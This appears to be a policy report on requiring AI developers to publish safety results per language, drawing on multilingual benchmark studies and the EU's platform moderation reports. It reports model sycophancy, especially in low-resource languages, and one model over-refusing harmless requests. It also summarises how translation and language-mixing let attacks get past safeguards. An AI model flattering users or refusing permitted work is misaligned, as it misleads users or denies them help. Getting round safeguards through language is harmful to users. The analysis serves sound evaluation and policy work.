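When translation changes a test's prompts, even a perfect judge can't make the results reliable. In the joint exercise, one English prompt asked the model to "forge" someone's handwriting, while the Malay version used a word that means "copy". The Malay prompt sounded more innocent, so a difference in the answers was little evidence of how safe the model was in Malay. Some Telugu prompts were translated from Japanese through English, so any mistake in the English carried over into the Telugu. Laws also differ between countries, so a prompt about copying "The Waste Land" tested nothing for Cantonese speakers in Canada, where T. S. Eliot's copyright has expired.

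Automated translation makes larger tests affordable but introduces errors. Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2026), in *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation*, used AI models to translate seven English test sets into 11 languages. The models sometimes refused to translate harmful requests. If a tester drops those prompts without reporting it, the translated test may lose some of its most dangerous material and make a model look safer in that language than it is. In the finished collection, 1.2% of the items the team audited were still in English, although they had passed the automatic format checks.

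Zhang and colleagues offer a way to find such problems after the fact. In their study, 22 of 61 model configurations were less safe in English than in low-resource languages, including all of Grok's, four of DeepSeek's and two of Claude's. DeepSeek's configurations gave unsafe answers to only about 3% of prompts across all languages, so a model that is less safe in English isn't necessarily dangerous. The pattern reappeared in 22 of 53 configurations on a second set of prompts, so it is less likely to be due to a quirk of the first set.

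To work out why answers were unsafe, Zhang and colleagues borrowed a method from school exams called item response theory. An examiner can estimate how able each pupil is and how hard each question is by looking at who got which questions right. Here each model configuration is a pupil, each prompt is a question and a safe answer counts as correct. The method estimates several things at once:

- how safe the configuration is in general;
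- how hard the prompt is in English;
- how much harder or easier the language makes prompts overall;
- how much harder or easier this prompt is in this language, after allowing for everything else;
- whether this configuration is unusually strong or weak in this language.

The method can separate these causes because every configuration was tested on the same 315 prompts in all ten languages, ten times each. If most configurations fail a prompt in every language, the prompt itself is hard. If they do worse in Javanese on nearly every prompt, the cause is the language. If they do as well as usual in Thai except on one prompt, the Thai version of that prompt needs checking. If only one model does badly in Korean, the problem lies with that model.

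The results alone could not show whether Javanese is harder in general or every Javanese prompt happens to be harder. The team therefore picked the 40 prompts on which the configurations behaved most alike across languages and used them as a fixed reference for the others. It also assumed that most prompts have little or no language-specific effect of their own.

In this analysis, 44% of the remaining prompts in Javanese and 34% in Swahili were harder than in English even after adjusting for each language's overall effect, compared with 17% to 27% in the other seven languages. The worst cases clustered in theft, property crime and weapons. Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in these effects, but bad translations were overrepresented among the most extreme cases. Native speakers examined 30 extreme cases with perfect translations and found a cultural or conceptual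 mismatch in 12, such as a reference to US Social Security numbers.

The method also has weaknesses. The list of the 100 most affected prompts depends on the baseline language. When the team replaced English with other languages, any two lists shared only a little over half their prompts on average. The method also inherits the judge's errors, and the human check covered 30 answers per language, too few to estimate what share of unsafe Javanese answers the judge caught. A regulator could sensibly use the method to find faulty prompts before developers run a required test. Publishing the adjusted scores in place of plain rates would be much riskier, because few readers could tell what the adjustment had done.

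### What an unsafe-response rate leaves out

Even an accurate unsafe-response rate counts only answers that a grader would call harmful. People also ask chatbots for opinions and advice, and a model can give speakers of one language worse answers without saying anything dangerous.

Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages*, published in July 2026, draws on 309,815 real conversations in which people gave Claude a subjective task. The sample covers three Claude models and the 20 languages most used on claude.ai. An AI model labelled which of 339 values, such as encouragement or accuracy, appeared in Claude's answers. The researchers then condensed the labels into four scales and adjusted for the task, the topic and the values the user expressed.

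Claude leaned most towards warmth in Hindi and Arabic, where it more often praised the user's ideas and work, and most towards rigour in English and Russian, where it more often challenged assumptions and asked for evidence. Its answers were most deferential in Arabic and most cautious in English. In Anthropic's example, two people ask for feedback on the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, and come away with different impressions of how good it is. Neither answer would count as unsafe, but the Hindi speaker might invest in a bad plan.

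That is an illustration, not a case Anthropic observed, and the company hasn't measured whether the differences affect anyone's decisions. It also doesn't know how much of the variation is desirable, since polite conversation follows different rules in different languages. The four scales capture only about 15% of the variation that remained after the adjustments. According to The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian*, Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the three models under study, assigned the labels. Anthropic tested the labelling on 800 conversations translated into eight languages but couldn't rule out some bias between languages. This evidence justifies more research, but requiring developers to publish a warmth score would be premature.

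Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users whether or not they are right, is easier to call a fault. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (Shah, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested six small open models in 38 languages on topics from entertainment to illegal activities. For each prompt, the researchers prepared one reply that agreed with the user and one that disagreed or refused, then calculated which the model rated as more probable. Mistral 7B favoured the agreeing reply 28.0% of the time in high-resource languages and 52.8% in low-resource ones. In five languages almost absent from the data used to train models to follow instructions, including Khmer and Lao, the figure was 57.2%.

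Training for particular languages seems to help only in those languages. Sarvam-M, an Indian model, favoured the agreeing reply about 20% of the time in both high-resource and low-resource languages, many of which are Indian, but 56.8% of the time in the five neglected ones. The gap between high-resource languages and those five was about as large for dangerous topics as for harmless ones.

However, a model that understood nothing would pick the agreeing reply about half the time, so rates near 50% may reflect incomprehension more than a habit of flattering the user. Chance is a less likely explanation where several models picked the agreeing reply more than 70% of the time, as they did on dangerous topics in languages such as Khmer and Lao. The wording of the translated replies might explain those rates instead. The models also never wrote their own answers, so the rates don't show how often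 a user would meet a sycophantic reply. Shah and colleagues left out the leading commercial models because the test needs detailed probabilities that outsiders can't obtain, so only the developers could run it on them.

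## Which languages a mandate could cover

The joint government exercise covered ten languages. *Global Security Blind Spots* (Migone, 2026) tested ten widely used models in English and 78 low-resource languages, which is closer to the range a serious mandate would need. For the harmful requests that each model had answered safely in English, the study measured how often the model answered the translated versions unsafely. This "bypass rate", averaged across the other languages, was 21.9% for the best model and 44.4% for the worst.

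These figures seem to conflict with the good results of several leading commercial models on MultiJail. But MultiJail is an old test that covers only three low-resource languages, and some of Migone's translations were garbled, so flaws in the tests may explain part of the gap.

### Why a league table would mislead

Migone's measure leaves out requests that a model already answers unsafely in English. This helps to isolate the effect of the language, but it can flatter a model that is unsafe everywhere. Suppose that two models each receive 100 harmful requests:

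| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Answered safely in English | 95 | 70 |
| Of those, answered unsafely in the other language | 24 | 14 |
| Bypass rate | 25% | 20% |
| Answered unsafely in both languages | 4 | 25 |
| All unsafe answers in the other language | 28 | 39 |

Model B has the lower bypass rate, but someone who speaks the other language would get harmful answers from it more often. A mandate should therefore require the plain unsafe-response rate in each language, and leave bypass rates to researchers who want to know why a model fails.

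Even the bypass rate didn't rank the models consistently. Using the same answers, Migone calculated it in three ways that were meant to estimate the same quantity but accounted for safety in English differently. Nine of the ten models changed rank across the three calculations.

Some of those moves may have been by a single place, between models with nearly equal rates. The worst average was also twice the best, so a reader could probably tell a very good model from a very bad one. But the difference between fourth and sixth place would mean little, and a newspaper that printed the ranking would be presenting the result of a statistician's choice of formula as a fact about the models. A law should fix the formula in advance so that developers can't each pick the one that suits them. The regulator could then publish rates with margins of error, or sort models into a few broad bands.

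Comparisons between languages have a different weakness. The models tended to do badly in the same language families, but the translations in those families also tended to be garbled, so Migone couldn't tell whether the language or the translation was the cause. The models also differed in which families they struggled with, and those differences held up in every check. A garbled prompt can't easily explain why one model struggles in a family that another handles well. Migone's data are therefore better evidence that a particular model is weak in a family than that the family is dangerous for every model.

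Badly translated test items can hide an accuracy gap between languages as well as create one. *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (2026) measured how much accuracy models lost outside English on tasks such as recognising toxic text. On the safety tasks, they lost 15 points in Swahili but 5 in Tamil. The paper attributes the difference to the translators, as people had translated the Swahili toxicity items and a language model had translated the Tamil ones.

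### What existing tests cover

Some multilingual safety tests cover far fewer than the usual 10 to 20 languages. The Frontier Model Forum cites AILuminate, a test that the industry consortium MLCommons offers in English, French and Chinese, with Hindi, Tamil, Malay, Korean and Japanese versions planned. Safety research is also concentrated on English. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (2025) reviewed nearly 300 publications and found about ten times as much work on English as on Mandarin, the second most studied language.

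The Microsoft Research survey that Bhatia and colleagues cited, *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (Uppadhyay, Beniwal and colleagues, 2026), examined 51 multilingual benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) on all subjects. The benchmarks covered 219 languages, but 82 of those languages appeared in only one benchmark. Most low-resource languages had tests for only one to three kinds of task. Safety accounted for about 1% of the tests in the languages with the least data, compared with 7% in those with the most.

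The survey also covered what developers reported for 23 recent models. Only two Claude models from Anthropic and two models from Cohere were released with safety results in several languages. A mandate would therefore require most developers to start reporting such results.

Safety tests tend to exist for languages where someone has funded them. *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World* (Mustafa and Wu, 2026) found that only 7 of 27 safety benchmarks focused on low-resource languages. Dedicated projects had produced good tests written by native speakers for Arabic, Indonesian and Bengali, but there were almost none for the languages of Central Asia, the Indigenous languages of the Americas or the languages of much of sub-Saharan Africa.

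A small project can build a safety test for a language such as Albanian, which has about 7.5 million speakers. *AlbanianLLMSafety* (Zaghouani, Aldous and Fejzullaj, 2026) describes the first publicly available safety test for the language, with 2,951 prompts in 11 categories such as self-harm, violence and health. A native speaker wrote the prompts in Albanian, as short questions or statements that a real user might type. The team used machine translation only afterwards, to give other researchers an English version. Each category has between 200 and 395 prompts, which is enough to find serious problems but too few to measure small ones.

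### How many prompts a reliable figure needs

Suppose that a model's true unsafe-response rate is 5% in English and 7% in Albanian. The standard formula for the number of prompts needed in each language to detect the difference is:

Prompts = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (5% × 95% + 7% × 93%) ÷ (7% − 5%)² ≈ 2,200

The 1.96 limits the chance of reporting a nonexistent gap to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the tester an 80% chance of detecting a real one. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, detecting small gaps requires large samples. The table illustrates the work for one model in 100 languages if two people grade every answer.

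| True rates in English and the other language | Prompts per language | Human judgements for 100 languages |
|---|---|---|
| 5% and 7% | 2,200 | 440,000 |
| 5% and 10% | 430 | 86,000 |
| 5% and 15% | 140 | 28,000 |

Many published tests are much smaller than the first row requires. Welo Data (2025), a company that sells multilingual training data, tested ten models in 79 languages with 210,000 model-prompt pairs. That is about 266 prompts per language for each model, enough to detect a ten-point gap but likely to miss a five-point gap. In *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, Llama 3.1 8B gave no unsafe answers to 50 English prompts of the most direct kind, but given the margin of error, the true rate could be as high as 7.1%.

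A leading developer could probably afford the 440,000 judgements. If each took two minutes, the grading would take about 14,700 hours. Mustafa and Wu report that one project in 28 languages paid professionals $19 to $54 an hour to translate and adapt its prompts. At those rates, grading would cost roughly $280,000 to $790,000 per model. Writing 220,000 prompts at ten minutes each would add $700,000 to $2 million, though developers could share the prompts. Measuring over-refusal equally well would require an equal number of harmless prompts. These illustrative figures leave out management, training and support for people who read disturbing material all day. A small developer releasing a free model couldn't afford costs on this scale.

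The prompts would also need replacing. Uppadhyay and colleagues found signs that models had trained on one older benchmark in 67.9% of the model-language pairs they checked, but no such signs for a newer benchmark of Indian languages.

Finding graders may be harder than paying them. Karya, an Indian company, reports in *Evaluating Multilingual LLMs at Scale* that it completed one of the largest multilingual human evaluations of language models, for Microsoft Research, within three weeks. Karya has a large network of workers in rural India, and few other places have an equivalent. AI judges are cheaper, but they make errors and may refuse to grade. In an early experiment for *AfriGuard* (2026), up to 70% of attempts to have a model grade answers to unsafe prompts in African languages failed or were blocked.

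Testing many languages at once also creates false alarms. If a model were equally safe in all 100 languages, about five would appear different from English by chance at the usual 5% threshold. *Lumen-bench* (2026), a test of 30 models that can operate software tools, adjusted for this across four languages. Under one set of instructions, it found that models broke the rules more often in Hindi and Portuguese than in English, but the gap did not hold across all the languages, instructions and checks. With 100 languages, the strictest adjustment would raise the number of prompts needed per language from 2,200 to about 5,300.

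A two-stage test would avoid most of this expense. Developers could first run 140 prompts in every language, then run 2,200 new prompts in each language where the first round suggested a problem. If the first round flagged ten languages, people would make 28,000 judgements in the first round and 44,000 in the second, or 72,000 in all. The second round would rule out most false alarms. The first round would miss many gaps of two or three points, but gaps of ten or twenty points matter far more to the people affected.

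### Choosing the languages

A list of official languages is easy for a legislature to defend and for a developer to plan around. India's constitution recognises 22 languages, and the European Union has 24 official ones. The EU's list leaves out many immigrants' languages, including Arabic and Turkish, so the law would give developers no reason to make their models safer in those languages. Al Sahili and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B refused 97.5% of unsafe prompts in an English test but 69.5% in the Turkish version, even though Turkish has plenty of digital text. An official list also steers developers towards languages that already have government backing, for which translators and written material are easiest to find.

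A mandate based on number of speakers would cover large languages that have little digital text. Bengali has about 230 million native speakers, according to Mustafa and Wu. In *Content Moderation in the Global South*, Elswah, Bhatia and Thakur (2025) estimate about 80 million speakers each for Swahili and Tamil and 10 million for Quechua, a group of Indigenous languages in South America. A threshold of 10 million would exclude Albanian, and Quechua would qualify only if the regulator counted all its varieties together. Developers can't alter these numbers, so the rule is hard to game. But it would make them test some languages whose speakers mostly use chatbots in another language or don't use them at all.

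Counting actual users directs safety work to the languages in which people use the model today. The U.S. Senate's LISTOS bill does this, with a threshold of 100,000 American users per language. But people avoid a chatbot that is bad in their language, or write to it in English, so a language can stay below the threshold because the model handles it badly. The developer then faces no pressure to improve it. A developer might also count messages that mix Hindi and English as English, which would lower the count of Hindi users.

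A fourth option is to require figures for every language that the developer says its model supports. This would discourage developers from exaggerating their language support. *CREST* (2025) describes a safety filter that supports 100 languages after training on 13, all of them high-resource. Mustafa and Wu mention another filter whose developers claim it supports 29 languages but evaluated it in only four. Even training a model in a language doesn't guarantee that it will understand that language well. In *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages*, Aya 101 understood very little Yoruba, although its developers had explicitly included Yoruba in its training.

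The obvious response to such a rule would be for developers to shorten their list of supported languages. A chatbot that no longer officially supported Amharic would still answer questions in Amharic, but its developer would no longer have to test its safety in that language. A law could close this loophole by covering every language the product answers in, or by requiring the product to warn users when nobody has tested its safety in their language.

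The Frontier Model Forum proposes three tiers of languages instead of a single cut-off. Developers would fully evaluate a set of high-priority languages, run basic evaluations in a second group, and set a safety floor for low-resource languages, with some targeted research. The Forum would choose the top tier by number of speakers, presence of dangerous groups, variety of scripts and language families, and availability of resources. It recommends covering more languages when testing whether people can get round a model's safeguards, because an attacker can use any language.

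Tiers are sensible when nobody can test everything, but these would give the least testing to the languages where small open models have shown the largest gaps. Using resource availability as a criterion makes this worse. The Forum wrote its guidance for weapons and hacking risks, where attackers' location matters more than it does for bad medical advice. If developers assigned the tiers themselves, they would also have a reason to keep a language their model handles poorly in a lower tier.

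A mandate could combine parts of these rules. Developers would run the short first-round test in every language that has enough users or appears in their marketing, plus a few others that the regulator draws by lot each year. The results would determine which languages got the long test. A developer would have some reason to care about safety in Albanian or Quechua even in years when neither was drawn, and couldn't escape scrutiny in a language by serving it so badly that nobody used it.

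### Dialects and mixed languages

A safety figure for Arabic may be a poor guide to how a model treats a Moroccan teenager writing in dialect. Mustafa and Wu found that 18 of the 27 safety benchmarks made no allowance for anything beyond the standard written language. On one Indonesian benchmark they describe, models that appeared safe in formal Indonesian gave unsafe answers much more often in colloquial Indonesian and in regional languages such as Javanese. The Albanian test uses only Standard Albanian and leaves out slang and the regional dialects, Gheg and Tosk, so Zaghouani and colleagues warn that it may underestimate the risks.

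Recruiting native speakers doesn't by itself ensure that a benchmark covers a language's dialects well. One Arabic benchmark in Mustafa and Wu's review collected 12,000 prompts from 110 people in eight countries, but about two-thirds of the contributors came from Egypt. Similarly, Elswah and colleagues found that social media companies often had moderators review posts in dialects other than their own, which led to many mistakes.

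Mixed language is harder still to cover, because 100 languages make 4,950 possible pairs. One experiment in Mustafa and Wu's review found that mixing languages within a sentence made attacks 46.7% more successful than English alone. In the same experiment, filters meant to protect users by blocking statistically unusual text also stopped 97.9% of harmless mixed-language queries and 87.1% of harmless Bengali ones.

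A regulator couldn't require a separate figure for every dialect and mix of languages, but it could require developers to base part of each language's test on how people write to the product. A Hindi test would then include Hindi mixed with English, and an Arabic test would include Moroccan and Egyptian Arabic in rough proportion to their use. Developers would report results for standard and everyday language separately. At the least, they should say which variety they tested, so that a score for Standard Albanian isn't mistaken for a score for all Albanian.

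### Would the figures help abusers?

Aziz and colleagues acknowledge that their own work could point attackers to a model's weakest languages, and say they concentrate on aggregate results partly for this reason. A mandate would increase the risk because it would cover the newest commercial models and could make their weaknesses public on the day of release, before the developer had fixed them.

However, abusers can find weak languages without a table. Someone with a translation tool can try a request in 20 languages in a few minutes and needs only one to work. Elswah and colleagues found that some social media users switched from Spanish to Quechua because they noticed that nobody moderated posts in Quechua. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) already gives detailed public results by language for eight open models. It also reports that one of them, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, resists attacks largely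 by refusing harmless requests as well. This finding is useful to buyers but of little help to attackers.

Ordinary users have no comparable way to find out. An Amharic speaker who gets one bad answer about medicine can't tell whether it was a fluke, and can't test 2,200 prompts with two graders to check. Sabadin and colleagues cite a 2024 study that found models were about three times as likely to produce harmful content in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones, even when the user had no bad intent. Secrecy hides this risk from the people affected and from the business buyers and journalists who might press the developer to fix it.

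There is some evidence that openness has done more good than harm. The 2023 finding that translation defeated GPT-4's safeguards gave attackers a working method, but OpenAI's later GPT-5.2 shows almost no gap between languages on MultiJail. The publicity evidently didn't prevent this improvement, though it may not have caused it, since models got better at most languages in those years anyway.

If developers report weapons and hacking results only to the regulator, the public table leaves out the most dangerous information. For other harms, the regulator could let a developer withhold a very bad result for, say, 90 days while it works on a fix, as long as it then publishes the result whether or not the fix worked.

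## Europe's rule that platforms report moderation by language

The European Union already requires some companies to publish safety figures for each language. Article 42(2) of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms, applies to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, including Facebook, TikTok and X. It covers how these platforms moderate users' posts, not how chatbots answer questions. But automated moderation also depends on software that can distinguish a threat from a joke in Latvian or Greek, so the law is the closest existing equivalent to a mandate for AI models.

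### What platforms have to report

At least every six months, each platform must publish the number of people who moderate content for the EU in each of its 24 official languages, along with their qualifications and language skills. It must also publish indicators of how accurate its automated moderation is in each language. Article 42 sets no minimum for any of this, so a platform with no Maltese-speaking moderators can comply by reporting zero.

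The first reports, due in November 2023, were hard to compare. DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council, found in *Learning more about platforms from the first Digital Services Act transparency disclosures* that X listed only the languages it considered most common among its EU users. LinkedIn listed eleven official languages but left out English. Snapchat published a table of "language support" without explaining what the people counted in it did.

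Platforms also chose their own definitions of accuracy. TikTok reported the share of automated decisions that nobody overturned, 98.6% in late 2023. X's *DSA Transparency Report* (2024) instead gave the share of appeals that succeeded, 17% for automated decisions. Since users appealed only 1.5% of those decisions, X would have scored about 99.7% by TikTok's method.

TikTok's method ignores every harmful post that the system missed. It may also make moderation look more accurate in neglected languages, because if nobody who reads Maltese reviews an appeal, a wrongly removed Maltese video can stay down and count as a correct decision. In TikTok's figures by country, Malta scored 99.2%, above Germany's 97.6%. At the time, TikTok had 837 people moderating German and none moderating Maltese.

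Since 1 July 2025, platforms have had to use a common template, set out in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024). For each type of automated system, they must report three numbers, which in their usual sense mean:

- **accuracy**, the share of all the system's decisions that are right;
- **precision**, the share of the posts it removes that really break the rules;
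- **recall**, the share of rule-breaking posts that it catches.

The template has a sensible method for assigning posts to languages. A German video with English subtitles counts as German if the speech breaks the platform's rules, as English if the subtitles do, and as both if both do. If only the images break the rules, the platform leaves the video out of its per-language figures.

Moderators count towards every language they speak at an upper-intermediate level or above, so one who speaks German, French and English that well is counted three times. A platform could raise some of its counts just by asking its existing staff which other languages they speak.

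The template doesn't specify which posts a platform should use to measure accuracy, precision and recall, so each platform chooses its own method and describes it.

### How eight platforms filled in the template

The first reports to use the template came out in February 2026 and cover the second half of 2025. They give researchers, journalists and citizens clearer, better organised information, according to the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026).

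*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) examined the reports filed by eight of the largest social media platforms. Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn and X gave accuracy figures by language. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube gave them by country, and Pinterest gave no breakdown. Facebook and Instagram covered all 24 official EU languages, LinkedIn covered 22 and X covered seven. The count of four platforms reporting by language may be too high, because another passage of the paper lists LinkedIn among those that reported by country.

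Figures by country are a poor substitute for figures by language. Belgium has three official languages, and most people in Ireland post in English, so readers can learn almost nothing about moderation in Irish from a figure for Ireland. Snapchat said that it generally doesn't track the language of posts, and that doing so is impossible for some kinds of content. Pinterest consists mostly of images. An AI developer would have less excuse for not reporting by language, because it would choose the test prompts and know their language.

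Some reports also contained careless errors. TikTok used country codes for seven languages, so Irish appeared as "ie" instead of "ga". X listed more English-speaking moderators than moderators in total. Trujillo and colleagues suggest that software should check every file before publication, which would be an easy way to catch missing languages and wrong codes. Their study covers only one round of reports, and some platforms may have corrected their mistakes in the next round, in August 2026.

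The DSA also has a public database where platforms record individual moderation decisions. It might have filled the gaps, but platforms don't have to give the language of the post. *Automated Transparency* (2024) found that about half of the records included a language, but that all of these came from Google Shopping, Google Play and Booking.com. An outsider therefore couldn't use the database to work out how many Polish posts a social network had removed.

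### How a system that catches nothing can be 99% accurate

Suppose 100 of 10,000 Latvian posts break the rules. A system that removes nothing is right about the other 9,900, so it is 99% accurate, although its recall is zero. A system that catches 90 of the 100 but wrongly removes 110 harmless posts makes 120 mistakes, so it is only 98.8% accurate and would look worse to a reader who saw only the accuracy figures.

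YouTube's overall figures for users' content follow this pattern. It reported an accuracy of 0.9892 and a recall of 0.0015, which would mean its automated systems caught three in every 2,000 violations. The table below shows the overall figures that Trujillo and colleagues collected.

The last column is *s*, the share of posts in a platform's test that broke the rules, calculated from the other three columns. The system missed *s* × (1 − recall) of all the test posts and wrongly removed *s* × recall × (1 − precision) ÷ precision. These two shares add up to 1 − accuracy, which gives *s*.

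| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of tested posts that broke the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 1.0000 | 0.9600 | 0.5200 | under 1% |
| Instagram | 1.0000 | 0.9700 | 0.7300 | under 2% |
| LinkedIn | 0.9900 | 0.9800 | 0.8700 | about 7% |
| YouTube (users' content) | 0.9892 | 0.8635 | 0.0015 | about 1% |
| X | 0.9884 | 0.9980 | 0.9865 | about 75% |
| YouTube (ads) | 0.9770 | 0.9627 | 0.9996 | about 59% |
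| Pinterest | 0.9200 | 0.9600 | 0.9300 | about 75% |
| TikTok | 0.9180 | 0.9760 | 0.9380 | about 96% |
| Snapchat | 0.8400 | 0.9400 | 0.9500 | none possible |

YouTube reported an accuracy of 0.9892, which is what it would have scored, to four decimal places, by removing nothing from its test set. That doesn't prove its moderation is useless, since YouTube also reported about 30 million actions taken on its own initiative against users' content in the same six months, and nearly perfect recall for ads. It may have calculated recall in an unusual way, for instance by comparing only fully automated removals with all known violations, but the reported figure doesn't show whether it did.

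The last column also suggests that the platforms measured very different things. Nearly all the posts in TikTok's test seem to have broken the rules, so TikTok probably tested its systems mostly on posts that had already been flagged. Recall measured on such posts leaves out violations that were never flagged. Facebook seems to have used something closer to an ordinary mix of posts, in which violations are rare, so its recall of 0.52 may reflect a tougher test rather than worse moderation.

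These inferences assume that each platform calculated its three figures from the same posts. Snapchat can't have done so, because its precision and recall would then imply an accuracy of at least 0.88, which is higher than the figure it reported. It may have averaged the results of several systems.

The template still improved on earlier reporting. TikTok announced an accuracy of 99.2% in *Digital Services Act* (2025), a post about its last report before the template. Six months later, it reported 91.8% on the template. Its moderation probably didn't get that much worse in that time, so most of the drop likely comes from the new definition.

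An AI mandate could repeat the mistake if it let developers report the share of all conversations in a language that ended safely. Few people ask a chatbot for help with a crime, so a model that helped every one of them could still score 99%. The unsafe-response rate avoids this problem as long as the law specifies the set of harmful prompts to test.

### Who used the moderator counts

Journalists and campaigners found the moderator counts much easier to use than the accuracy scores. After the first reports, DutchNews.nl's *X has just one person proficient in Dutch on moderation team* (2023) reported that X had one Dutch speaker among 2,294 moderators, a figure readers can understand without knowing what recall means. INACH, a network of groups that campaign against online hate, published *Overview of the latest transparency reports under the DSA*, which reproduced the counts by language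 for Meta (which owns Facebook and Instagram), TikTok and YouTube but didn't mention accuracy by language.

But the raw counts don't show whether a platform has enough moderators for the number of posts, and the DSA doesn't require platforms to publish the number of posts in each language. So in *Language Disparities in Moderation Workforce Allocation by Social Media Platforms*, Tonneau and colleagues estimated these numbers from 375 million tweets and a random sample of about 26,000 YouTube videos, and compared them with moderator counts from the 2023 and 2024 reports.

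Researchers found that Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic, whose speakers live mainly outside Europe, had fewer moderators relative to their volume of content than English did. On average, these languages got 55% of English's allocation on YouTube and 7.5% on X. YouTube gave most other European languages proportionally more moderators than English.

X's figure probably exaggerates the gap. X counted all its moderators as English speakers, so a person who spent all day on Spanish posts still counted toward the English total. But this way of counting can't explain the differences between other languages. X had about as many moderators for Italian as for Bulgarian, although people wrote 78 times as many posts in Italian, according to The Media Leader's *Social platforms’ ‘language blind spots’ in content moderation bring brand safety concerns*. Bulgarian had more moderators relative to its posts,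 but still only one for about 92,000 posts a day.

About 16 million X users in the EU, or 14% of its users there, had no moderator for their national language. The same was true of 8 million LinkedIn users and 7 million Snapchat users. The study doesn't show how much harm followed. A platform with good software may need fewer moderators. Tonneau and colleagues also point out that even English may not have enough moderators.

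The Media Leader, which covers advertising, presented the study as a warning that ads in languages other than English could appear next to abusive posts. As the platforms' customers, advertisers are the readers with the most obvious power to change things, but there is little sign that they used it. When Meta cut back its moderation in 2025, agency leaders expressed concern, but no sustained boycott followed.

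### What changed after the reports began

X's first report listed moderators for 11 official EU languages, and its second listed seven. Kroet (2024) reports in *X seeks DSA compliance with auto content check, company says* that X had dropped Bulgarian, Croatian, Latvian and Polish. The practical loss may have been small, since X had previously listed only one speaker each of Bulgarian, Croatian and Polish. Anna Zizola, X's EU policy lead, said the company had found automated tools more effective than people and that the cut didn't break the law. In late 2025, X still gave accuracy figures for only seven languages.

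TikTok's record is more mixed. In its first report, it listed one or two moderators each for Maltese and Irish. The table shows what happened next, using figures from TikTok, INACH and Kroet's *TikTok rolls out more European content oversight but lacks Maltese and Irish experts*.

| Language | October–December 2023 | January–June 2024 | July–December 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irish | 0 | 0 | not listed |
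| Maltese | 0 | 0 | not listed |
| Estonian | 7 | 6 | 17 |
| Croatian | 17 | 8 | 29 |
| Latvian | 10 | 10 | 22 |
| Lithuanian | 9 | 10 | 19 |
| French | 650 | 634 | 509 |
| German | 837 | 597 | 532 |
| English | 2,334 | 1,498 | 1,524 |

TikTok kept saying that it covered at least one official language of every EU country. This was true of Ireland and Malta because English is an official language in both.

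Part of the drop in the large languages may reflect a change in how TikTok categorized moderators who review photos and profiles. Between the first two columns, English, French and German together lost 1,092 moderators, the number not assigned to any language rose by 1,095, and the company's total barely changed.

The increase in Estonian, Croatian, Latvian and Lithuanian moderators is the best evidence in these reports that a platform added moderators in response to the rule. TikTok had 34 moderators across the four languages in the first half of 2024 and 87 in the second half. Many other languages lost moderators between late 2023 and late 2024. Dutch, for example, fell from 162 to 99, and Polish from 201 to 146. This pattern is roughly what one would expect if TikTok wanted to improve its most embarrassing figures.

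But Maltese and Irish had the most embarrassing figures, and Kroet had put them in a headline. If bad publicity had driven the hiring, TikTok would probably have started with those languages, since hiring two Maltese speakers would have cost it very little. It may instead have added staff in the Baltic countries and Croatia for reasons unrelated to the reports, or changed how it counted its moderators. Its Croatian moderators also handled Serbian posts, so some of the Croatian increase may have had little to do with the EU.

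It is difficult to tell what effect the rule has had. Before 2023, most of what outsiders knew about moderation by language came from leaks, so nobody can check whether the numbers were already rising or falling. The first group of very large platforms also came under the law at the same time, so they can't be compared with similar platforms that didn't have to report.

Disclosure probably didn't cause the wider cuts to moderation staff, but it didn't prevent them. Social Media Today reported that TikTok had 26% fewer human moderators in the EU by mid-2025 than in September 2023. The company also put hundreds of moderation jobs at risk in the United Kingdom, where the DSA doesn't apply. A general shift to automation explains both better than a reaction to European reports does.

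The clearest response came from the European Commission, which demanded internal documents from X about its moderation staff in May 2024 (*Commission requests information from X on decreasing content moderation resources*, 2024). It cited X's report, which showed that the number of moderators had fallen by almost 20% and moderation coverage had dropped from 11 languages to seven. X had nine days to answer the questions about its staff, and the Commission could fine it for incorrect or misleading answers.

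The request was part of an investigation the Commission opened in December 2023 into X's handling of risks, among other things. The counts were useful because the Commission already had the power to ask whether X was protecting its users. If the Commission could only have checked whether a table was complete, it would have had no grounds to object to an accurate count of zero.

The request also concerned the cut in staff, not missing data. Trujillo and colleagues say that the Commission could fix the missing language figures by enforcing the existing rules more strictly, and they mention no penalty against any platform for omitting them. If a platform faces no penalty for omitting a bad figure but gets bad headlines for publishing it, it has a good reason to omit it. An AI mandate would create the same incentive unless the regulator treated omitting a language as itself a violation.

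### Languages the reports left out

The DSA requires figures only for the EU's official languages, so platforms could report on others as they liked. TikTok said it had moderators for Arabic and Turkish but didn't say how many. In its first report, Google put staff who moderated Catalan, Basque, Breton, Occitan and Corsican into a category called "Unknown", along with staff who worked in several languages. Catalan has millions of speakers, far more than Maltese or Irish, but they couldn't find out whether YouTube had any moderators who could read Catalan.

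X reported how many of its moderators speak Arabic and Hebrew, although the law didn't require it to. Without those figures, Tonneau and colleagues couldn't have calculated how little of X's moderation went to Arabic. X could stop publishing the figures at any time without breaking Article 42.

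## Loan and credit card disclosures

A Maltese speaker who learned from TikTok's report that it had no Maltese moderators could do little with the information. By contrast, the US Truth in Lending Act has since 1968 required lenders to tell borrowers what a loan costs, so that borrowers can compare offers and pick a cheaper one. Economists have tested these kinds of disclosures on large numbers of real borrowers, and their results give some idea of whether people would act on a safety figure for their own language.

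### Why lenders have to state an annual percentage rate

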